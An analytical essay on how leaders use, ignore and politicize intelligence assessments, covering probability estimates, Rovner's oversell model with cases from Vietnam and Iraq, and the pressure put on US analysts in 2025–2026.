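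Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a set of estimates like this always implies a single number. If a leader thinks each adviser is equally likely to be right, the combined probability is the plain average, which for estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent is about 69 percent. If some advisers are more credible, the leader should use a weighted average that gives their estimates more weight.

Reasonable changes to the weights do not alter the result much. Giving the Red Team and the team leader half as much weight as the other two still produces 69 percent, and leaving out the Red Team raises the figure to 78 percent. Obama would have had to give the Red Team's 40 percent about three-quarters of the total weight to arrive at 50 percent. In an interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that the president had in effect relied most on the least credible estimates.

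Someone with no information might also say "fifty-fifty" about any yes-or-no question. Obama's advisers had considerable information, and nearly all of them thought bin Laden was more likely than not to be at the Abbottabad compound. Answering "fifty-fifty" discarded their information and judgments, along with any difference in their credibility.

Obama may have been allowing for the consequences of a failed raid. In *The Point Of Probabilities*, Kay recalls the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Tehran, which may have lost Jimmy Carter a second term. The damage a failure would do is a reason to demand better odds before acting, but it doesn't make bin Laden less likely to be in the house. A leader who demands better odds and also lowers the probability for fear of failure counts that fear twice.

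A better defense of Obama is that advisers tend to be overconfident, as Friedman later found in his survey of officials. That would justify moving the average some way toward 50 percent. But even moving it halfway gives about 60 percent, and the Canadian analysts' forecasts had been too cautious. Obama ordered the raid anyway, so the lost information did no harm. The loss would have mattered if he had thought the raid worthwhile only at a probability above, say, 60 percent.

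Averaging works only if the advisers have seen the same evidence, as Morell said they had. Friedman and Zeckhauser give an example in which the evidence differs. Two analysts each start with a 5 percent estimate that a state will attack its neighbor. One learns that the state is secretly importing arms and moves to 30 percent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40 percent. The average of 35 percent would be too low, because each analyst lacks the other's evidence. If the two signs are independent, their likelihood ratios are about 8.1 and 12.7, and multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 19 by both gives a probability of about 84 percent.

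### Numbers and the fear of false precision

Numbers would have prevented the misunderstandings of 1951 and 1961, and they allow agencies to score their forecasts. Opponents reply that figures make analysts seem to know more than they do. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. The National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend".

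Friedman and colleagues tested whether such fine distinctions in probability carry information. They took 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions in a forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. They rounded the forecasts to the coarser steps that verbal expressions allow, including the official seven. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the loss of accuracy did not depend on extreme probabilities or short time horizons.

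The loss on a single forecast can be small. Directive 203 uses "likely" for chances of 55 to 80 percent, so the word covers both a 57 and a 78 percent chance. A reader who assumes the midpoint, 67.5 percent, is off by 10.5 points in either case, which adds about 0.011 to the expected Brier score. The result answers Lowenthal's question for these forecasters, but most of them worked outside government, and the tournament used only questions with a clear outcome.

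A more serious worry is that a number may look scientific enough to encourage leaders to take reckless risks. Friedman and colleagues examined this in their 2017 experiments. Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or mission to aid local forces, with the odds given either in words or as percentages. Participants then rated their support for acting and for waiting for more information on seven-point scales.

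- **National War College:** Among 208 officials who read all three scenarios, percentages lowered support for acting by 0.10 points, too little to distinguish from chance.
- **Air University:** Among 199 students in a program for officers and civilian officials, who read only the hostage scenario, average support fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with percentages. Support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.
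- **Online:** Among 1,458 members of the public, percentages lowered support for acting by 0.45 points.

None of the three groups became more reckless. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious is weaker, because only one of the two groups of officials showed a clear drop in support.

The drop may also have occurred because the words implied better odds than the numbers. In the hostage scenario that the Air University students read, the captives were "likely" to be at the site, and soldiers were "very likely" to bring them out alive if they were there. The numerical version gave 65 and 80 percent, for a combined chance of 52 percent. As readers typically interpret those words, the combined chance would be 59 percent. The risk of harming civilians was "unlikely" in the verbal version and 35 percent in the numerical one, but readers typically take "unlikely" to mean 16 percent.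 The wording alone could therefore have made the raid look more attractive, even though participants saw all seven expressions printed in order below the scenario.

When people had to produce the estimates themselves, using numbers made them less accurate. The War College officials and 1,561 online participants answered 35 questions on world affairs, some with percentages and some with the seven expressions. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14 percent worse, or 6 to 11 percent worse under other ways of converting the words to numbers. Their answers were also more extreme, averaging 26 points away from 50 percent, compared with 19 points for those who used words. The weakest participants accounted for most of the gap in scores, which was not statistically significant among those who scored better than the median.

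This is compatible with the tournament result. The rounding test compared each forecast with a coarser version of itself, and it included only people who had made at least 25 forecasts in a year. Practiced forecasters' percentages seem to contain information, while those from people answering a one-off survey may mostly reflect unjustified certainty.

The Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in its regular reports in January 1976. Its future director, Samuel Wilson, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, so could analysts. As Marchio recounts in *If the Weatherman Can* (2014), analysts added a percentage for the probability of a judgment and a letter for their confidence in the sources. The agency then surveyed 750 readers. Only 128 replied, and most of them liked the percentages but not the letters.

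The agency dropped the letters but kept the percentages until at least August 1977. Marchio thinks the practice faded mainly because the officials who had pushed for it left. One analyst who took part also blamed poor training and failure to track whether the judgments proved accurate, a check that weather forecasters get every day. In January 2015 the agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood.

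## Why leaders ignore or bend intelligence for political reasons

A leader can understand and believe an intelligence report and still have political reasons to ignore it or want it changed. Acting on it might lose the leader votes, and publishing it might undermine a policy the leader has already defended in public.

### Neglect, excessive harmony and politicization

Some friction between analysts and leaders is normal, because leaders have to make decisions even when analysts are uncertain. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) describes three conditions that go beyond this friction: neglect, excessive harmony and politicization.

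Neglect means ignoring assessments or cherry-picking the ones that support a chosen policy. Before Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, its intelligence analysts doubted that victory was assured or that Israel's Lebanese allies were reliable. According to Shlomo Gazit, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, Prime Minister Menachem Begin and Defense Minister Ariel Sharon did their best to keep Gazit's successor out of cabinet meetings, so ministers never heard these doubts.

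Analysts and leaders in a relationship of excessive harmony no longer challenge each other. Rovner's main example is Israel in 1973, when ministers shared the analysts' mistaken belief that Egypt would not attack. He also cites the Bay of Pigs landing, before which President Kennedy trusted the assurances of CIA director Allen Dulles, whom he regarded as a master spy. The plan depended on how much Cubans resented Fidel Castro, but the CIA never studied that question seriously and nobody in the White House insisted that it should.

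Politicization means manipulating intelligence assessments to reflect policy preferences. It is direct when a leader or an aide demands a particular finding, or fills an agency with compliant officials. It is indirect when leaders signal which findings they would welcome, for example by inviting only like-minded analysts to brief them or by asking the same question until the answer changes. In 1976, President Ford approved Team B, a panel of outside hardliners who challenged the official estimate of Soviet aims. Rovner counts Ford's approval as indirect politicization.

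Indirect politicization is hard to tell from ordinary management. In the 1980s Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, edited analysts' drafts closely and sent many back. He said he wanted more rigorous work, but some analysts suspected he wanted more hawkish conclusions. Rovner considers a document that shows pressure on analysts the best evidence of politicization, but few such documents survive. Without one, he requires complaints from several sources, a sudden departure from normal procedure and a final text that hides uncertainty or dissent.

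### Why waiting is politically safer

Even a leader who believes a warning may find it politically safer to wait. In the earlier invented example, a neighbor has a 30 percent chance of attacking, and precautions are worth taking above 10 percent. Suppose a prime minister must decide whether to call up the reserves as a precaution. The country would be better off if she did.

Her own political stakes are different. If she calls up the reserves and no attack comes, voters blame her alone, and she suffers 1 unit of political damage. If she waits and the attack comes, voters split 4 units of blame equally among her, the intelligence chief, the army and the previous government, so she again suffers 1 unit. With a 30 percent chance of attack, her expected damage is 0.7 if she acts and 0.3 if she waits. Acting is politically safer for her only when the chance of an attack is above 50 percent.

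The leader has an even stronger incentive to wait if a call-up would deter the attacker, because the public would then see only an expensive false alarm. She would suffer the 1 unit of damage whether or not the enemy had planned to attack, so waiting would be safer for her unless an attack were certain.

Real leaders have faced both kinds of blame. David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff, lost credibility after the costly alert of May 1973, although his caution was defensible. After the Hamas attack of 2023, Benjamin Netanyahu pointed to reassurances from the security services. But leaders cannot count on sharing the blame. Golda Meir resigned in April 1974, days after an official inquiry cleared her of direct responsibility for the surprise attack of October 1973. If the prime minister in the example expected to bear all 4 units of blame, she would act at any probability above 20 percent.

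### The warnings about the Iraqi insurgency

In 2004, the year after the United States invaded Iraq, the National Intelligence Council repeatedly warned the Bush administration that the Iraqi insurgency was deepening and spreading. It judged that the cause was the American occupation, not foreign fighters. Robert Hutchings, the council's chairman at the time, recalled that policymakers were unwilling to look at conclusions "so contrary to their hopes and expectations" (quoted in Pielke, 2025, *The Politicization of Intelligence, Part 2*).

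A pessimistic estimate leaked to the press that September, during the presidential campaign. A White House spokesman dismissed the analysts who wrote it as "pessimists and naysayers", and President Bush said that the CIA was "just guessing", as Rovner recounts. The Wall Street Journal called the leak part of a CIA "insurgency" against the president.

If Bush had accepted the council's diagnosis, he would have had to admit before an election that the occupation was creating its own enemies. He may also have believed the analysts were wrong, and his public remarks fit either explanation.

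Hutchings thinks the warnings could have changed the administration's direction before Iraq descended into chaos. He has a stake in that view because he led the council whose advice the administration ignored, but the violence did grow much worse over the next two years. The council had identified a cause, but it is less clear what a president who accepted its judgment would have done. He might have withdrawn troops, or sent more to restore order, as Bush did in 2007.

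### Why leaders pressure analysts they could ignore

No law required Bush to read the council's reports, let alone follow them, and leaders also have their own advisers and sources. Pressing analysts to change a finding risks a scandal if the public learns of it. Rovner therefore asks why any leader would take that risk instead of ignoring the finding. Psychology can explain why leaders dismiss unwelcome reports, but not why they would want them rewritten.

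Rovner's oversell model begins when a leader publicly commits to a policy. After that, changing course looks weak, and a contrary intelligence estimate threatens the leader's reputation. The commitment must also be controversial. Rovner uses the term "critical constituency" for any domestic group that can wreck the policy or end the leader's career, such as the voting public, the legislature, the leader's own party or a single-issue movement.

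To win over such groups, the leader tries to show that everyone responsible for national security agrees. The support of intelligence agencies is especially valuable because they hold secret information and have a reputation for neutrality. Critics cannot easily rebut evidence that a minister says must stay classified. But honest estimates are full of caveats and disagreements, which make them less persuasive in a speech. The leader therefore makes the case for the policy with more certainty than the evidence supports. An agency known to disagree could expose the exaggeration, so the leader presses it to agree.

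A leader who uses an agency's endorsement to win public support needs voters to believe the agency is independent. Suppose an independent agency would endorse a claim 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. An endorsement is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so it should raise a voter's confidence in the claim from 50 percent to 80 percent. If voters know that the leader can always obtain an endorsement, it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and their confidence should stay at 50 percent. Pressure therefore works only while the public is unaware of it, and Rovner expects the agencies' support to become less persuasive the more leaders use it.

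Rovner's model predicts that leaders will politicize intelligence only when they have made a public commitment and face a critical constituency. The stronger both conditions are, the more direct the pressure should be. Rovner tests this against three other explanations. Leaders might politicize intelligence because they are personally close to intelligence chiefs, because the agencies are organizationally close to policymakers, or because the agencies depend on leaders for money and protection.

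The insurgency warnings of 2004 do not fit the model well. Bush was firmly committed to the war and faced an organized opposition in an election year, yet the known response was to neglect and ridicule the warnings. One possible reason is that the leak had already made the disagreement public, so there was less to gain from suppressing it.

Leaders may also need a particular finding for legal reasons, even if voters never hear of it. Pielke describes how the Trump administration in 2025 wanted analysts to support the claim that Venezuela's government was directing an invasion of the United States. Their agreement would have helped the administration justify deportations under the Alien Enemies Act.

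### Vietnam in 1964 and 1967

Rovner first compares two occasions when intelligence undercut President Johnson's policy in Vietnam. In late May 1964 Johnson asked John McCone, the CIA director, for an analysis of the "domino theory", the belief that if South Vietnam fell to communism its neighbors would follow. American policy was based on this theory. A presidential directive that March had warned that almost all of Southeast Asia would probably come under communist control if South Vietnam fell.

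The CIA's Board of National Estimates, chaired by Sherman Kent, replied on June 9 that no country in the region, except possibly Cambodia, was likely to fall quickly. American power in the Far East depended on island bases from the Philippines to Japan, which the United States would still have. Willard Matthias, an analyst for the board, had gone further the day before in a paper on world trends. He argued that nationalism was splitting the communist states and that European allies thought Washington exaggerated conflicts in distant regions. He seriously doubted that the war could be won and thought a "prolonged stalemate" was the most the United States could hope for.

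Rovner found no sign that either paper affected policy. McCone did not mention the papers in his detailed notes of his meetings with Johnson, and neither did McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, in his many memos to the president. Nobody pressed the board to change its mind. Johnson continued to say in public that the future of all Southeast Asia was at stake.

Johnson had little reason to care what the board thought. He had avoided any specific commitment on how to fight the war, and few Americans were following it. In an April poll, 42 percent said they paid no attention to Vietnam and another 21 percent said very little. In the first week of June, only 465 of about 69,000 letters to the White House concerned the war.

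By 1967 Johnson had sent nearly half a million troops and publicly committed himself to a strategy of attrition. His officials spoke of a "crossover point", after which the enemy would lose fighters faster than it could replace them. To show that this point was near, they needed to know how many fighters the enemy had. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, studied captured documents and concluded that the enemy force was perhaps twice as large as the American military command in Vietnam reported.

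Much of the dispute concerned village militias and political organizers. The military command did not regard them as soldiers, since many were lightly armed women, children and old men. Adams estimated that part-time irregulars laid the booby traps that caused a fifth of American casualties. In August George Carver, the CIA's special assistant for Vietnam, proposed listing the military and other categories separately. The two sides' figures then looked like this:

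| Category | Military command | CIA |
|---|---|---|
| North Vietnamese troops and Viet Cong main and local forces | 121,000 | 121,000 |
| Administrative services | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Guerrillas | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Village militias | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Political organizers | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| **Total** | **431,000** | **491,000** |

The totals differed by only 60,000, and the head of military intelligence in Vietnam accepted the idea. But either total would have been embarrassing. General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, pointed out in a cable that the press had been given a figure of about 299,000 while the command was "projecting an image of success". Reporters would conclude that the enemy had grown by more than 120,000.

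When the two sides met in Saigon in September, the officers refused to accept any total above 300,000. Carver cabled Richard Helms, now CIA director, that they were "stonewalling, obviously under orders". Robert Komer, the Johnson aide who ran the program to win over the countryside, complained that the CIA's count would produce a "politically unacceptable total". Carver gave way after Helms sent him a cable whose text was still classified when Rovner wrote. Helms later said he did not remember ordering a deal, but had wanted the question settled and did not care which figures they agreed on.

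The final estimate, issued in November, put enemy strength at 223,000 to 248,000. It described the militias and organizers but gave no numbers for them. The CIA did not add a dissenting footnote, although agencies routinely added one when they disagreed.

The estimate did count these irregulars among enemy losses, which came to about 170,000. That was 76 percent of the lower figure for enemy strength, so the crossover point seemed to have passed already. The same losses were 35 percent of the CIA's August total. Within a week General William Westmoreland, the American commander, cited the estimate on television as evidence that the United States was winning.

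Johnson now needed that evidence. His approval rating had fallen from 74 percent in June 1964 to 38 percent in September 1967, and nearly half of Americans called Vietnam the country's most important problem. Democrats in Congress were attacking the war openly, and a large antiwar movement had formed.

Wirtz denies that this dispute was a case of politicization. He argues that Adams's methods were poor and that counting the enemy was traditionally the military's job. He adds that a White House determined to impose a number would not have let the agencies argue for months. Rovner replies that an administration interested only in accuracy could have accepted the August compromise.

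The evidence on political pressure favors Rovner. Some of the most striking testimony comes from Adams's own memoir, including a claim that the officer in charge of the military's count privately thought the CIA was right. But Abrams and Carver both described a ceiling set for political reasons, and they sent their cables during the dispute, before either had a historical reputation to defend. Leaders can suppress a bad estimate as well as a good one, so evidence of pressure doesn't settle whether Adams's number was correct.

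Johnson's role in the pressure is less certain. Much of it came from the military command, which had its own record to protect, and Rovner found no evidence that the president personally pressed Helms. Johnson did ask Helms on September 6 for a list of American achievements in Vietnam, and Helms supplied it three days later, during the Saigon talks.

Johnson was also much closer to Helms than he had been to McCone, which could explain why he ignored the CIA in 1964 and his aides pressured it in 1967. Rovner accepts that this theory predicts the same broad outcome but thinks it explains the timing less well. Johnson's commitment and the opposition to it also both grew between 1964 and 1967, so comparing the two years cannot show that both were necessary.

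### Washington and London before the Iraq war

The American and British governments are a better test, because in mid-2002 each met only one of the two conditions. The Bush administration was strongly committed to confronting Iraq but faced little opposition at home after the September 11 attacks, while Tony Blair's government faced strong opposition but had not firmly committed itself to war. If Rovner is right, pressure on analysts should have increased in Washington when opposition appeared, and in London when the government became more firmly committed.

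The rival explanations differ on whether British or American agencies should have come under more pressure. If closeness to policymakers causes politicization, Britain should have had more of it. Its Joint Intelligence Committee, which issues the government's main assessments, includes policy officials as well as intelligence chiefs and aims for a single agreed view, whereas American agencies draft their estimates without policymakers and can record dissents. The United States should have had more if the cause is agencies' dependence on political leaders, because American agencies needed the White House's protection after failing to prevent the September 11 attacks.

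Rovner describes three phases in how the Bush administration handled intelligence on Iraq. Before September 11, the administration mostly ignored its intelligence agencies. Paul O'Neill, then treasury secretary, recalled that CIA director George Tenet was careful to tell the president how little the agency knew about Iraq's weapons. After the attacks, officials asked whether Saddam Hussein had been involved, and on September 21, 2001, the CIA told Bush that Iraq and al-Qaeda were rivals. Pentagon officials disliked this answer, but instead of pressing the CIA to change it, they set up their own unit to look for links.

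The third phase began in the summer of 2002, when Senate Democrats questioned the case for war and asked for firmer evidence. According to Rovner, the White House then stopped ignoring the agencies and began pressing them to support its case in public.

In London, Blair's staff helped edit a public dossier on Iraqi weapons that drew on the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments. When Blair presented it on September 24, 2002, he said the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. An official review under Lord Butler later found that Britain's foreign intelligence service had few sources in Iraq, and that those sources could offer only hearsay on key issues.

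Rovner concludes that the American and British intelligence systems, though very different, behaved alike because their leaders faced similar political pressures. The American sequence supports him well, since the same officials bypassed the agencies in 2001 and pressured them a year later. The British timing is harder to fit, because London published the dossier six months before the March 2003 invasion but, by his own account, did not firmly commit to military action until shortly before it. His model fits the British case only if a partial hardening of policy in 2002 counts as a commitment. The two cases are also not independent, because the allies were planning together.

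### Whether pressure changed the Iraq assessments

Official inquiries in the United States and Britain blamed poor collection and analysis for the errors about Iraq's weapons and did not find that leaders had forced analysts to change their conclusions. The American inquiries included one by a Senate committee in 2004 and one by a presidential commission in 2005. In Britain, the Butler inquiry and three others agreed. A later British inquiry under Sir John Chilcot found in 2016 that Blair's office had not improperly influenced the dossier's text, but that the government had presented its judgments about Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty.

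These findings cover less than they seem to. The presidential commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence they received. Inquiries also tend to ask analysts whether anyone made them change a judgment, which may uncover orders but miss subtler influence. An analyst who has learned what superiors want to hear may change a judgment without realizing it.

Several officials complained of pressure. Anonymous analysts said supervisors had told them their doubts were not what the administration wanted. Others noticed that more hawkish colleagues got better access to policymakers. One relatively obscure CIA analyst championed the disputed view that Iraq's aluminum tubes were meant for a nuclear program, and was soon briefing senior officials.

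Paul Pillar, the senior American intelligence officer for the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, made the best-known insider's case in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006. He argued that the Bush administration had decided on war with Iraq for reasons other than the intelligence, which it used mainly to justify the decision. Analysts knew which answers would be welcome, and he thought this had influenced them, perhaps without their noticing. Pillar had helped produce a public paper on Iraq's weapons in October 2002 and later said he regretted it. That admission makes him more credible, though he also had an interest in shifting blame for the estimates to the White House.

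Jervis doubts that pressure explains the estimates of Iraq's weapons. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* reprints a letter in which he argues that if it did, the agencies' assessments would have moved toward what the administration wanted, and on Iraq's links to terrorism "they never did". Jami Miscik, the CIA's head of analysis, had threatened to resign unless the White House stopped pressing her, but her complaint was about those links, not the weapons. Jervis also points out that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war believed Iraq had such weapons.

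His argument shows that analysts could resist pressure and did not need it to believe in the weapons, but it does not show that pressure had no effect. The White House wanted analysts to reverse their view on terrorism, while on weapons it wanted them to state more firmly what they already thought likely. A little pressure might be enough to get a firmer statement but fail completely to get a reversal.

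Changes in the estimates of Iraq's weapons are consistent with political pressure but do not prove it. In December 2000, before Bush took office, American agencies judged that Iraq had up to 100 tons of chemical agents. By October 2002 they thought it probably had at least 100 tons, so the earlier maximum had become the minimum. Rovner argues that the assessments grew more alarming in the second half of 2002 without new information to justify the change. But part of the change came from analysts mistaking more frequent satellite photography for more activity at chemical sites.

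Rovner (2012) attributes the flawed estimates to policy pressure before the war. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that pressure made analysts sound more certain and discouraged them from reconsidering their conclusions. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no banned weapons in the following months, but neither country's agencies seriously reassessed their estimates.

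Exaggeration in public is easier to establish than pressure on analysts, because investigators can compare leaders' speeches with the classified reports. The paper on Iraq that the US government published in October 2002 left out many of the caveats and disagreements in the classified estimate. In 2008 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that intelligence did not support statements by Bush and his secretary of state suggesting that Iraq and al-Qaeda had a partnership. Leaders can exaggerate in this way without influencing what analysts write, so a finding that nobody pressured the analysts does not clear leaders of misleading the public.

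### When leaders are entitled to reject advice

Hutchings thought the administration was wrong to ignore the insurgency warnings, but he accepted that political leaders "often had valid reasons" for disregarding his council. A president, unlike an analyst, can be voted out of office, and has to weigh costs, alliances and public support, which an estimate may not cover. Leaders also sometimes know things that analysts do not, especially from private talks with foreign governments.

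The Vietnam paper of June 1964 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a leader neglected intelligence or legitimately rejected it. The Board of National Estimates rejected the domino theory, which held that neighboring countries would fall one after another, but warned that losing South Vietnam would damage American credibility. Johnson could have accepted the whole paper and still sent troops to protect that credibility. In his memoir, McNamara cited the paper's warning about credibility but left out its rejection of the domino theory.

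A leader who rejects an assessment after weighing it should be able to say which part is wrong or what other consideration outweighs it. Rovner found no sign that Johnson's advisers did either in 1964. When Bush said the CIA was "just guessing" about Iraq, he did not identify an error, though he may have given better reasons in private.

### Analysts with preferences of their own

Analysts can also bend intelligence. SMU's *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence* defines politicization to include analysts coloring their findings to suit their own views. They may do this because they oppose a policy on principle or want to protect their agency from blame if it fails. They can also leak a finding to damage the policy. In December 2007, U.S. intelligence agencies published their judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003. Critics accused them of interfering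 in policy, while opponents of the Bush administration were relieved that the estimate had made war less likely. An estimate can help one side without the analysts intending it to.

A leader's suspicion of intelligence agencies can reinforce itself. A leader who fears sabotage looks for more agreeable analysts, and other analysts see this as an attempt at manipulation. They become more guarded or hostile, which confirms the leader's fears. Rovner sees this pattern in Richard Nixon's relations with the CIA. Nixon believed that the agency had helped defeat him in the 1960 election by allowing the spread of the false idea that the Soviets led in missiles. As president, he stopped reading his daily intelligence summary.

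Even if Nixon was right about the CIA's bias, ignoring its reports was a poor response. An analyst who dislikes a war might write gloomy reports in 90 percent of the months when it is going badly and 60 percent of the months when it is going well, and encouraging reports in the rest. A gloomy report would then be only 1.5 times as likely in a bad month as in a good one, so the president would be right to discount it. But an encouraging report would be four times as likely in a good month (40 percent) as in a bad one (10 percent), so the president should give it more weight.

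## Punishment of analysts and self-censorship

If a president dismisses an analyst over an unwelcome finding, some other analysts may soften their conclusions or avoid the subject for fear of the same treatment. The United States since 2025 is a recent test of this effect, because the Trump administration removed senior intelligence officials after reports that contradicted the president, and then went to war with Iran.

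### Prendergast's "yes men"

Workers can have a reason to agree with a supervisor even when the supervisor wants the truth, as the economist Canice Prendergast showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). The blog post *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, explains the model. A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity and pays an employee to produce a better one, which takes effort. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can judge the employee's work only by how close it comes to his own estimate. This test is reasonable because two careful estimates should both fall near the truth, but the employee can also pass it by finding out what the boss thinks.

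Intelligence analysts are in a similar position, because a single outcome rarely shows whether an estimate was sound. Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to give up incentive pay so that their workers stay honest. The pressure to conform also makes firms more likely to centralize decisions.

In this model a sensible boss would hide his opinion until the employee had reported. Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. These bosses may want to show dominance, or their own superiors may judge them by whether their staff agree with them. The second explanation resembles Rovner's oversell model, in which a leader needs the agencies' agreement to persuade the public. Punishment gives analysts a further reason to conform, since they could lose their jobs for an honest report.

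Analysts may also defer to a superior simply because of rank. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) recalls working as a junior analyst in Baghdad in March 2005, when a general sat down at her laptop and deleted a graph that showed attacks rising. He told her to print the result because he was due to speak to the president in an hour, and she did.

### What a welcome report is worth

Suppose an analyst reports each month on whether a bombing campaign is working, and the president wants to hear that it is. The analyst's honest judgment is right 80 percent of the time. After a colleague loses his job over a pessimistic report, the analyst starts reporting success half the time, regardless of the evidence. The table shows the reports the president would receive over 200 months if the campaign was working in half of them.

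| Report | Months when the campaign is working (100) | Months when it is failing (100) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest analyst: "working" | 80 | 20 | 4 in favor |
| Honest analyst: "failing" | 20 | 80 | 4 against |
| Frightened analyst: "working" | 90 | 60 | 1.5 in favor |
| Frightened analyst: "failing" | 10 | 40 | 4 against |

A president who thinks a welcome conclusion is 50 percent likely to be true should raise that estimate to 80 percent if the honest analyst reports it, but only to 60 percent if the frightened analyst does. An unwelcome report is equally informative from either analyst, because the frightened analyst writes one only when the evidence supports it. But the president receives 50 unwelcome reports from the frightened analyst instead of 100.

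The damage depends on whether the president knows the analyst is frightened. Suppose he should prepare another plan whenever the chance of failure is above 30 percent. A welcome report from an honest analyst leaves a 20 percent chance of failure, so he doesn't need another plan. The same report from the frightened analyst leaves a 40 percent chance. If the president knows this, he should prepare whichever report he gets, so the analyst's work no longer affects his decision. Otherwise, he will be unprepared in 60 of the 100 months that end in failure, instead of 20.

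The frightened analyst could also write nothing instead of something false. The ratio for welcome reports would still be 4, but the president would hear nothing in 40 of the failing months. He could read silence as bad news only if fear were its sole cause, and analysts have many other reasons not to write, such as a lack of evidence or a full schedule.

### The Tren de Aragua assessment

In late January 2025 Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, asked for an assessment of the links between Venezuela's government and Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Curlee, by then an official at the National Security Council, passed the request to the National Intelligence Council. She says the question nearly matched the wording of the Alien Enemies Act, which the administration later used to deport alleged gang members.

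The council answered in February that the government was probably not directing the gang. CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* uses press reports to reconstruct what followed. President Trump invoked the act on March 15, and five days later The New York Times reported that the assessment contradicted him. On March 24 Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the council's chairman to "rethink" the assessment and asked for a new one that reflected "basic common sense". According to the Times reporters Savage, Barnes and Haberman, Kent wrote on April 3 that it needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president.

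The analysts largely held to their judgment. *Venezuela* (2025), the National Intelligence Council's final memo, dated April 7, describes the gang as a set of loosely organized cells, probably too small and decentralized to coordinate large-scale migrant smuggling. The analysts concluded that the Venezuelan government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang. The FBI partly dissented because detained migrants had said in interviews that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members move to the United States. The other agencies thought those migrants had a reason to lie.

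ODNI approved the memo for release on May 5. The following week Gabbard dismissed Mike Collins, the council's acting chairman, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her deputy chief of staff called them "Biden holdovers" who had "politicized intelligence" (Defense One, *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump's Venezuela-gang claims*, 2025). Gabbard's office also said it had fired the two for opposing Trump but gave no examples, according to an Associated Press report carried by WOKV. ODNI officials told the Washington Examiner that whistleblowers had accused Collins of "deliberately undermining" the president's agenda (*Gabbard purges 'Biden holdovers' on National Intelligence Council*).

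CSIS considers whether Kent's request had an innocent explanation, since a month had passed, new interviews with migrants had come in, and policymakers often ask analysts to revisit a question. That could explain the March 24 email, but in the April 3 email Kent gave a political reason. Even in March, he argued that sending gang members was a hostile act whether or not the Venezuelan government had tasked them, which sidestepped the question the analysts had been asked. ODNI called the Times's article about the emails "false and fabricated".

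The request for a rewrite and the dismissals are well documented. The claim that Gabbard dismissed the two because of the memo is a strong inference from the timing. The pressure did not reverse the finding, so any effect of the dismissals would have to show up in later reports.

### The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency

American aircraft struck three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22, 2025, and Trump declared Iran's program "completely and fully obliterated". In a preliminary assessment that soon leaked, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed the program by only a few months. According to Just Security, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth countered with CIA, Israeli and international reports that the strikes had set it back by years.

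On August 22 Hegseth dismissed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Curlee writes that the administration fired Kruse over the assessment. Military Times (2025) reported that the assessment had angered Trump, but that the Pentagon gave no reason for the dismissal. Hegseth removed two other senior officers the same day, and the administration had already dismissed the head of the National Security Agency and several military commanders, so Kruse might have lost his post even without the assessment.

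Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said that without an explanation he could only assume the dismissal was a political decision meant to create "an atmosphere of fear". Analysts also had to guess the reason, and the leaked assessment was the obvious one. The dismissal could therefore have discouraged them even if Hegseth had a different reason.

### Clearances and withdrawn reports

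The administration also acted against people who had left government. Intelligence officers need a security clearance to see secret material, and many depend on it for private work after they leave. According to Curlee, Trump revoked the clearances of 51 former officers on his first day in office, and Gabbard revoked 37 more in August 2025. Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026) reports that the second group included serving officials, and that many of them had worked on the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election.

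The CIA later withdrew 19 finished reports on subjects that included white-nationalist terrorism, violence against LGBT people and women's reproductive health. John Ratcliffe, the agency's director, said the reports had failed to meet standards of objectivity, but Curlee says Ratcliffe offered no evidence for this. The administration also referred John Brennan, a former CIA director, for criminal investigation over the agency's assessment of the 2016 election.

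Curlee thinks these measures taught analysts that even old work could end a career. Dismissals remove only the people dismissed, but a withdrawn report or a lost clearance can worry anyone who has signed a controversial judgment. Her account comes from inside the White House and the CIA, but she is also a party to the dispute. She told Reuters that the administration fired her from the National Security Council in 2025 for being transgender.

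### Evidence that analysts hold back

The CIA has an ombudsman who handles complaints about bias and surveys employees every year about the integrity of analysis. In July 2026 The Atlantic's Shane Harris reported that the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis had risen "significantly" since Trump returned to office. His article, which Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes at length, relies on several people familiar with the results. Some respondents felt pressure to reach preferred conclusions. According to Raw Story, they cited Gabbard's revocation of clearances and the president's public misrepresentation of intelligence.

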